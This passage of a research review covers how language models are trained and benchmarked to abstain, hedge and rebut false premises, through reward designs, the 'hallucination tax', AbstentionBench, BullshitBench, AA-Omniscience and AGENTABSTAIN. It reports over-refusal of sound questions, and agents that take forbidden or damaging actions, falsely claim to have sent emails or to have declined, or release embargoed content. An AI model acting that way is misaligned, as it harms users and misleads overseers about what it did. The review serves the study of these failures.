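Their proposal is to write a confidence target $t$ into the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$. Substituting these values into the threshold formula gives

$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{1 + t/(1-t)} = t$$

A 90% target therefore needs a penalty of 9 points, and a 75% target needs 3. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but that penalty corresponds to a 67% target.) Stating the target lets the same model answer more readily in some uses than in others. Vempala and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and comparing a model's error rates at different targets is an easy way to check it.

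An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues supports the point about incentives. They trained each of three models in two ways, with right-or-wrong rewards and with rewards that penalised errors, then tested them on two sets of questions with a penalty for errors. The models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This is partly expected, because the test used the same kind of scoring as their training. But better incentives were clearly not enough, since these models scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, in only one of the six comparisons.

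Stated targets have also had little effect so far. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with targets of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it with targets of 65% and 85%. Raising the target reduced the share of trivia questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control where the training reward ignored the stated target, so tying the reward to the target did not visibly make the model more responsive to it. Each training run used only 504 questions, and a longer run might work better.

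Changing the reward doesn't always work either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models using TruthRL, a method that gives +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. It set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 or +0.5, which should make a model answer only when its confidence is above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points, whereas the experiment by Jha and colleagues produced large changes. One possible reason for the small effect is that a model stops learning from a question once all its responses to it earn the same score, as they do when it always abstains.

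Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and score the number directly. Let $s$ be the stated confidence and $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model loses $(s - y)^2$ points, its expected loss is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$$

This is lowest when $s = p$, so the best policy is to state the true probability, and each user can then choose a threshold. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* instead bases the reward on how closely the model's own sampled answers agree in meaning, which misses confident errors.

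Right-or-wrong grading also explains some hallucinations less well than others. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing gains less than 0.3% of a point on average. Such a small gain seems unlikely to teach a model much by itself. A model could more easily learn to guess on questions where it has a fair chance, and then also guess on questions where it has almost no chance.

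### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found evidence of such a spread. They trained four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all meant to be solvable. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward.

Shi, Zhao and Song then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after, a relative fall of 73%. They report that the fall could exceed 80%, and most of the trained models declined almost none of the questions.

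To reduce the damage, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering solvable problems, for example by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". The model earned the point on an unanswerable problem only if it answered "I don't know". The last two columns of the table show averages of the published accuracy on five sets of solvable problems.

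| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions declined: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Solvable problems right: standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |
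| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

The mixture worked very well for the three larger models, which after training declined far more unanswerable word problems than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had before any training. The smallest model barely changed until 30% of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable.

All the training problems were mathematical, so the jump to 99% on factual questions may mean that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, as Shi, Zhao and Song conclude. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, and all five tests of solvable problems were mathematical, so the models may instead have refused to answer anything outside mathematics.

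The reward also gives models a reason to decline hard problems that have solutions. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $s$ the chance that it would solve the problem if it could be solved. Answering earns $(1-u)s$ on average and declining earns $u$, so the model should decline when

$$s < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If a model can't tell flawed problems from sound ones and 10% are flawed, it should decline any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. If half are flawed, it should decline all of them. Real models can partly tell the difference, but their accuracy on solvable problems still tended to fall as the share of unanswerable ones rose. Some training labels were also wrong, since about 13% of a sample of the problems o3-mini altered failed a manual check.

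The tax comes from what the reward leaves out, and other training recipes can avoid it. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 checkpoints and found that the model declined slightly more biography requests after reinforcement learning than before it.

Reinforcement learning can also distort the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. In a talk about the paper, Vempala cites OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training, even though that training reduced hallucinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewarded models only for accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, confidence measures based on the model's outputs often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used the model's internal state worked about as well as before, once they refitted it to the trained model.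 The training evidently changed how the model expressed its uncertainty more than it erased the underlying information.

### Better answers or better-placed abstentions?

*Abstain-R1* directly compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same small model. Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples, with reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. For comparison, they trained a copy by imitation alone, for the same number of steps, on DeepSeek-V3's responses to the same problems. The last column gives $d'$, calculated as before from the published rates.

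| Training of Qwen2.5 3B | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.43 |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 0.97 |
| Supervised, 4,600 examples | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 0.99 |
| Supervised, with the extra problems | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 1.49 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 1.54 |
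| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.30 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives the best overall balance, because the last model got the most answerable questions right. But imitation training on the larger dataset separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones at least as well, so reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly with answering. Copying DeepSeek-V3's reasoning may have hurt the small model's answers because it couldn't reproduce that reasoning reliably, which would be another case of a model learning from a source that knows more.

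For answerable questions, Liang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". That puts the threshold at −1, so the reward teaches the model to notice flawed questions but discourages it from declining sound ones, however hard they are. When they removed the penalty for abstaining, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. The resulting $d'$ of 1.28 is almost the same as with the penalty, so the penalty changed how often the model abstained but had little effect on how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

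Accuracy on answerable questions also fell more than in the experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song. A copy trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten points more than the finished model, though it declined almost no questions. On a benchmark not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues provide the best comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised training for teaching a model to recognise its own ignorance, which flawed questions don't test. They trained separate copies of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same data using either TruthRL or the supervised method R-Tuning.

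Models trained with TruthRL's standard reward answered more questions than models trained with R-Tuning, and got a smaller share of their answers wrong, in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 51 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions after TruthRL, and 33 right and 25 wrong after R-Tuning. In the other four, one method answered more questions and the other made fewer errors per answer.

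To find out why TruthRL did well, they compared it with a simple filter. The original model answers every question, and a separate measure of confidence withholds the least confident answers until the same number remain. The number of errors left after any such method is

$$W_{\text{after}} = W_{\text{before}} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{withheld errors}$$

"Corrected" counts wrong answers that training made right, and "broken" counts right answers that training made wrong. A filter can't correct or break answers, so it can only help by withholding wrong ones.

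The original models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a filter based on how much sampled answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better than the filter at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from correcting the original models' wrong answers. Per 100 questions answered, these corrections outnumbered the right answers that became wrong by about five.

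This suggests training a model only to answer well and using a filter to decide when it should abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations. Each filter was set to let through as many answers as the method in its row gave. UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

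| Method | Wrong answers with this method | Filter on the original model | Filter on a model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter on the original model beat R-Tuning without changing the model's answers. The filter on the accuracy-trained model had the fewest errors in every row, but its lead over TruthRL was small and came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. On average, it did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two. Even so, the filter lets a developer choose how often the model answers, whereas TruthRL largely fixes this during training.

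These results don't support Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain in the right places. The classifier learns from supervised labels matched to what the model knows, the same information that R-Tuning uses. These labels seem to work better for training a separate judgement about the answer than for teaching the model to say "I don't know". Reinforcement learning improves the answers, which is different from teaching the model to hedge in the right places.

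Terven and colleagues reached a similar result with Qwen3-14B. They trained a selector to decide which answers to show, using 8,000 of the model's own answers marked right or wrong. A simpler filter used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted on 500 further questions. The table averages results over confidence targets of 65% and 85%, and the score includes the penalty for errors.

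| Method | Trivia questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction stating the target | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning recipes | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 |

Reinforcement learning improved greatly on the instruction alone, but its results varied so much between runs that none of the differences between recipes was reliable. The selector did better than the simple filter in all three of its runs and took about a third as long to train as a reinforcement learning run. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, so reinforcement learning might still catch up with a larger training budget.

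The selector's advantage only partly carried over to another dataset. On Natural Questions, 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and every method, including the selector, had an average score below zero. Correcting the marking errors found in the partial review brought the selector's score close to zero but not above it, so there was still no evidence that it did better on those questions than a model that always says "I don't know".

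## How well do current models place their hedges?

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Commercial chatbots are much larger, and their developers publish little about training, so the evidence on where they hedge comes mainly from tests of the finished products. These tests need to measure whether a model rebuts false premises, whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer, and whether it still answers when it does. Most cover only one or two of these.

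### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025, covers an unusually wide range of unanswerable questions. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 16, added a collection of flawed arithmetic problems, and made three more datasets by deleting the background information from mathematics and science questions. The 20 datasets cover six reasons not to give a direct answer:

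- nobody knows or agrees on the answer;
- the question has a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience;
- the accompanying information leaves out something necessary;
- the user's meaning is unclear.

The 20 models tested did well only on the first kind. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well on average as the 8-billion-parameter version.

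Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary chatbots they came from and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to excel, and the models often invented the missing information. When one of them was allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its answers became more accurate, but it abstained as often as before or less. Both models had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, so reinforcement learning isn't the only training that can discourage abstention.

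Successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 show the effect of each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. The exception was questions with missing information, where supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention, perhaps because the training data contained few such prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then made the model less likely to abstain, which is consistent with the "hallucination tax" that Shi, Zhao and Song measured.

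An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models and added few needless abstentions. The AI judge that scored the responses was right 88% of the time on a human-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little.

These models are now old. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten chatbots in 2026, including some newer ones. The chatbots leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, which came from three of the same source datasets. Within each family, the larger model was usually better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, whereas size hardly mattered in AbstentionBench.

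### Rebutting nonsense

BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, is harder than FalseQA because its 100 questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in combinations that make no sense. Three AI judges decide whether each response clearly rejects the question, objects in part but still engages with it, or accepts it. Arena, a site that compares AI models, gives these rates of clear rejection:

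| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had the best result outside Anthropic, at 78%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

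Newer models don't always do better. In May 2026, the changelog of *BullshitBench v2* recorded 34 clear rejections, 39 partial objections and 27 acceptances for the chat version of GPT-5.5. The same model clearly rejected only 8 of the 55 general questions in the benchmark's first version and accepted 27. Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Arena's chart shows several model families in which reasoning reduced rejections, though it includes only models that got worse.

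All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. This is a real danger, since the model that Wang and colleagues trained on cancer myths objected to every sound question about cancer. We therefore can't tell from Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 91% whether it checked premises well or objected too readily.

A methodology critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the charts refer to "detection" when the judges grade what the model does about the nonsense. One response failed because it built a scoring framework around a made-up concept instead of refusing. The critique is right about the label, but a model that notices a problem and carries on anyway hasn't rebutted the premise, and the user may well keep believing it.

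Anthropic has also run its own test, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report published with the model) covers false premises separately from factual recall. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the model outscored the other Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

### Abstaining on obscure facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests recall of specialised facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If $R$ and $W$ are the percentages of right and wrong answers, the net score and the "hallucination rate" are

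$$N = R - W, \qquad h = \frac{W}{100 - R}$$

The second measure is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis lists the leading models on each measure separately, but any two of the figures determine the others. For example,

$$R = \frac{N + 100h}{1 + h}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got about 59% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

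| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable knows more, but when it doesn't know an answer it usually gives a wrong one. Which model is more useful depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong answer costs $c$ times what a right one is worth, the two come out equal when

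$$58.6 - 4.6c = 68 - 22c, \qquad c \approx 0.54$$

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the model with the best rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly everything. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the newer version, 4%, but isn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the earlier version with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

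None of these figures directly measures how many declined questions a model could have answered, but a comparison of two Claude models gives a hint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was almost the same, so right and wrong answers must have increased by about the same amount. If the two models know roughly the same facts, Mythos 5 was declining questions that it would have got right about half the time.

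That is close to ideal for this test, because its scoring rewards answering only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and guesses with exactly a 50% chance don't change the score on average. For a user who would penalize errors more heavily than the test does, Mythos 5 was the better model. But Mythos 5.1 may also have learned new facts, in which case its additional guesses were right less than half the time.

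### Did rebuttals improve faster?

The published figures don't show that models have improved faster at rebutting false premises than at abstaining on obscure facts. We would expect faster improvement in rebuttals if accepting false premises were easier to train away than making factual errors.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a net score only slightly above zero. A year later the best score was 54, on a version without the questions that had become too easy. Some of that gain comes from greater knowledge, but Carbon's wrong-answer rate of 5% shows that a leading model can also abstain well. Over roughly the same period, rebuttals of false premises improved greatly at Anthropic and much less elsewhere. AbstentionBench doesn't fit the prediction either, because its models did well on questions with unknown answers and poorly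 on false premises.

The developers also have different strengths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 37% of the nonsense questions, but its Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates among strong models. Anthropic's models are the best at rejecting nonsense questions, but Claude Fable 5.1 often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead in 2025 to a low hallucination rate, but a year later Fable 5.1 led on accuracy instead. These differences probably depend more on what each developer chose to train for than on how hard each kind of error is to fix.

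But the comparison is a weak test of the two-kinds account. The two benchmarks cover different models, and some of the nonsense takes expert knowledge to recognise. More importantly, wrong answers about obscure subjects are mostly unassociated errors, which Cheang and colleagues found easy to train away. Under the account, progress should be slow only on associated errors, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, and AA-Omniscience doesn't count those separately.

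### One doubtful claim in twenty

A model giving a one-word answer only has to decide whether to hedge, but in a long answer it also has to decide which claims to hedge. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, a warning at the end that the answer may contain mistakes is true, but the reader still has to check all 20.

The squared penalty from the previous section shows how little such a warning is worth. If the model states confidence $s_i$ in claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, the average penalty is

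$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

| How the model expresses doubt | Average penalty | Claims it flags for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident in every claim | 0.050 | None |
| 95% confident in every claim | 0.0475 | All 20, equally |
| 50% confident in two claims, one of them the false one | 0.025 | 2, including the false one |
| 50% confident in two true claims | 0.075 | 2, both true |

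The second and third answers are both perfectly calibrated. In the second, 95% of the claims given 95% confidence are true, and in the third, half of those given 50% are true. Only the third helps the reader find the mistake, so calibration alone can't show whether a model places its hedges well. The last answer is worse than one with no hedges, because it casts doubt on two true claims and still presents the false one as certain.

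Placing hedges gets harder as models become more accurate. At a moderate threshold, the detector that Cheang and colleagues built from Llama's internal state caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. If one claim in 20 contained such an error, the detector would flag about ten true claims for every false one, so only 9% of its flags would be right. If 8 of 18 claims were false, about the share in the biographies that Becker and colleagues' retrained model wrote, 60% of its flags would be right. The detector did better on unassociated errors, catching 87% and wrongly flagging 7.5% of correct answers. Even with only one such error in 20 claims, 38% of its flags would be right, which would be useful to someone checking facts if these rates carried over to long answers.

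AbstentionBench gives some indirect evidence of where models express doubt in longer text. Kirichenko and colleagues normally had a judge assess only a reasoning model's final answer, but in one test they also gave the judge the preceding reasoning. The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the answers did, and the models often answered definitively anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but often fail to say so.

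Copying all that doubt into the answer wouldn't solve the problem, because much of it concerned questions the model could answer. When the judge counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to stop and question itself. The judge gave each response a single yes or no, so the test can't show which claims the doubt was about.

Expert reviewers can judge individual claims, though they rarely produce a simple score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on long biology tasks, which teams of experts carried out with the model's help. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated how new minor variations on existing work were, and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. Looking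 up facts wouldn't correct these judgements. A model can get every fact in a research plan right and still be overconfident about the plan's most important claim, that the work is new.

### Agents that should stop

An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do damage that a later hedge won't undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled the flight before finding that they couldn't make the new booking, which left the user without a flight.

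The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, much like the twin questions in FalseQA. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ has an expected score of at most $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 25%.

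The 17 models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the others. The table shows the two best models and the one with the widest gap. It also gives $d'$, calculated as before by treating every failure to act as a needless abstention. These $d'$ values are a rough guide, because an agent may also fail through lack of skill.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right | $d'$ |
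|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 1.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.22 |

The two leading models have almost the same score but fail in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops too rarely, while Opus 4.7 fails to act when it should about as often as it acts when it shouldn't. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiplying the first two columns gives 59.2%, almost exactly its paired score. A model's ability to do a task is therefore almost unrelated to whether it will notice when it shouldn't do it.

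Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Each model attempted each task only once, and different developers' models ran in different agent software, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

Agents were best at recognising that they lacked the right tools, which is a simple fact about their situation, with an average paired score of 67%. Schulman's team fixed a similar problem, ChatGPT claiming to have sent emails, with about 30 examples. Agents did worst when two sources contradicted each other, scoring 28%, because they had to notice the conflict themselves.

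On the tasks that called for abstention, agents took no forbidden action and clearly declined 59.9% of the time. In another 17.8% of cases they stopped, which did no harm, but didn't tell the user why. In 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, the most worrying cases, the agent told the user it had declined after it had already acted or produced the report it should have withheld. When the reason to stop only came up during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. GPT-5.4, for instance, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.
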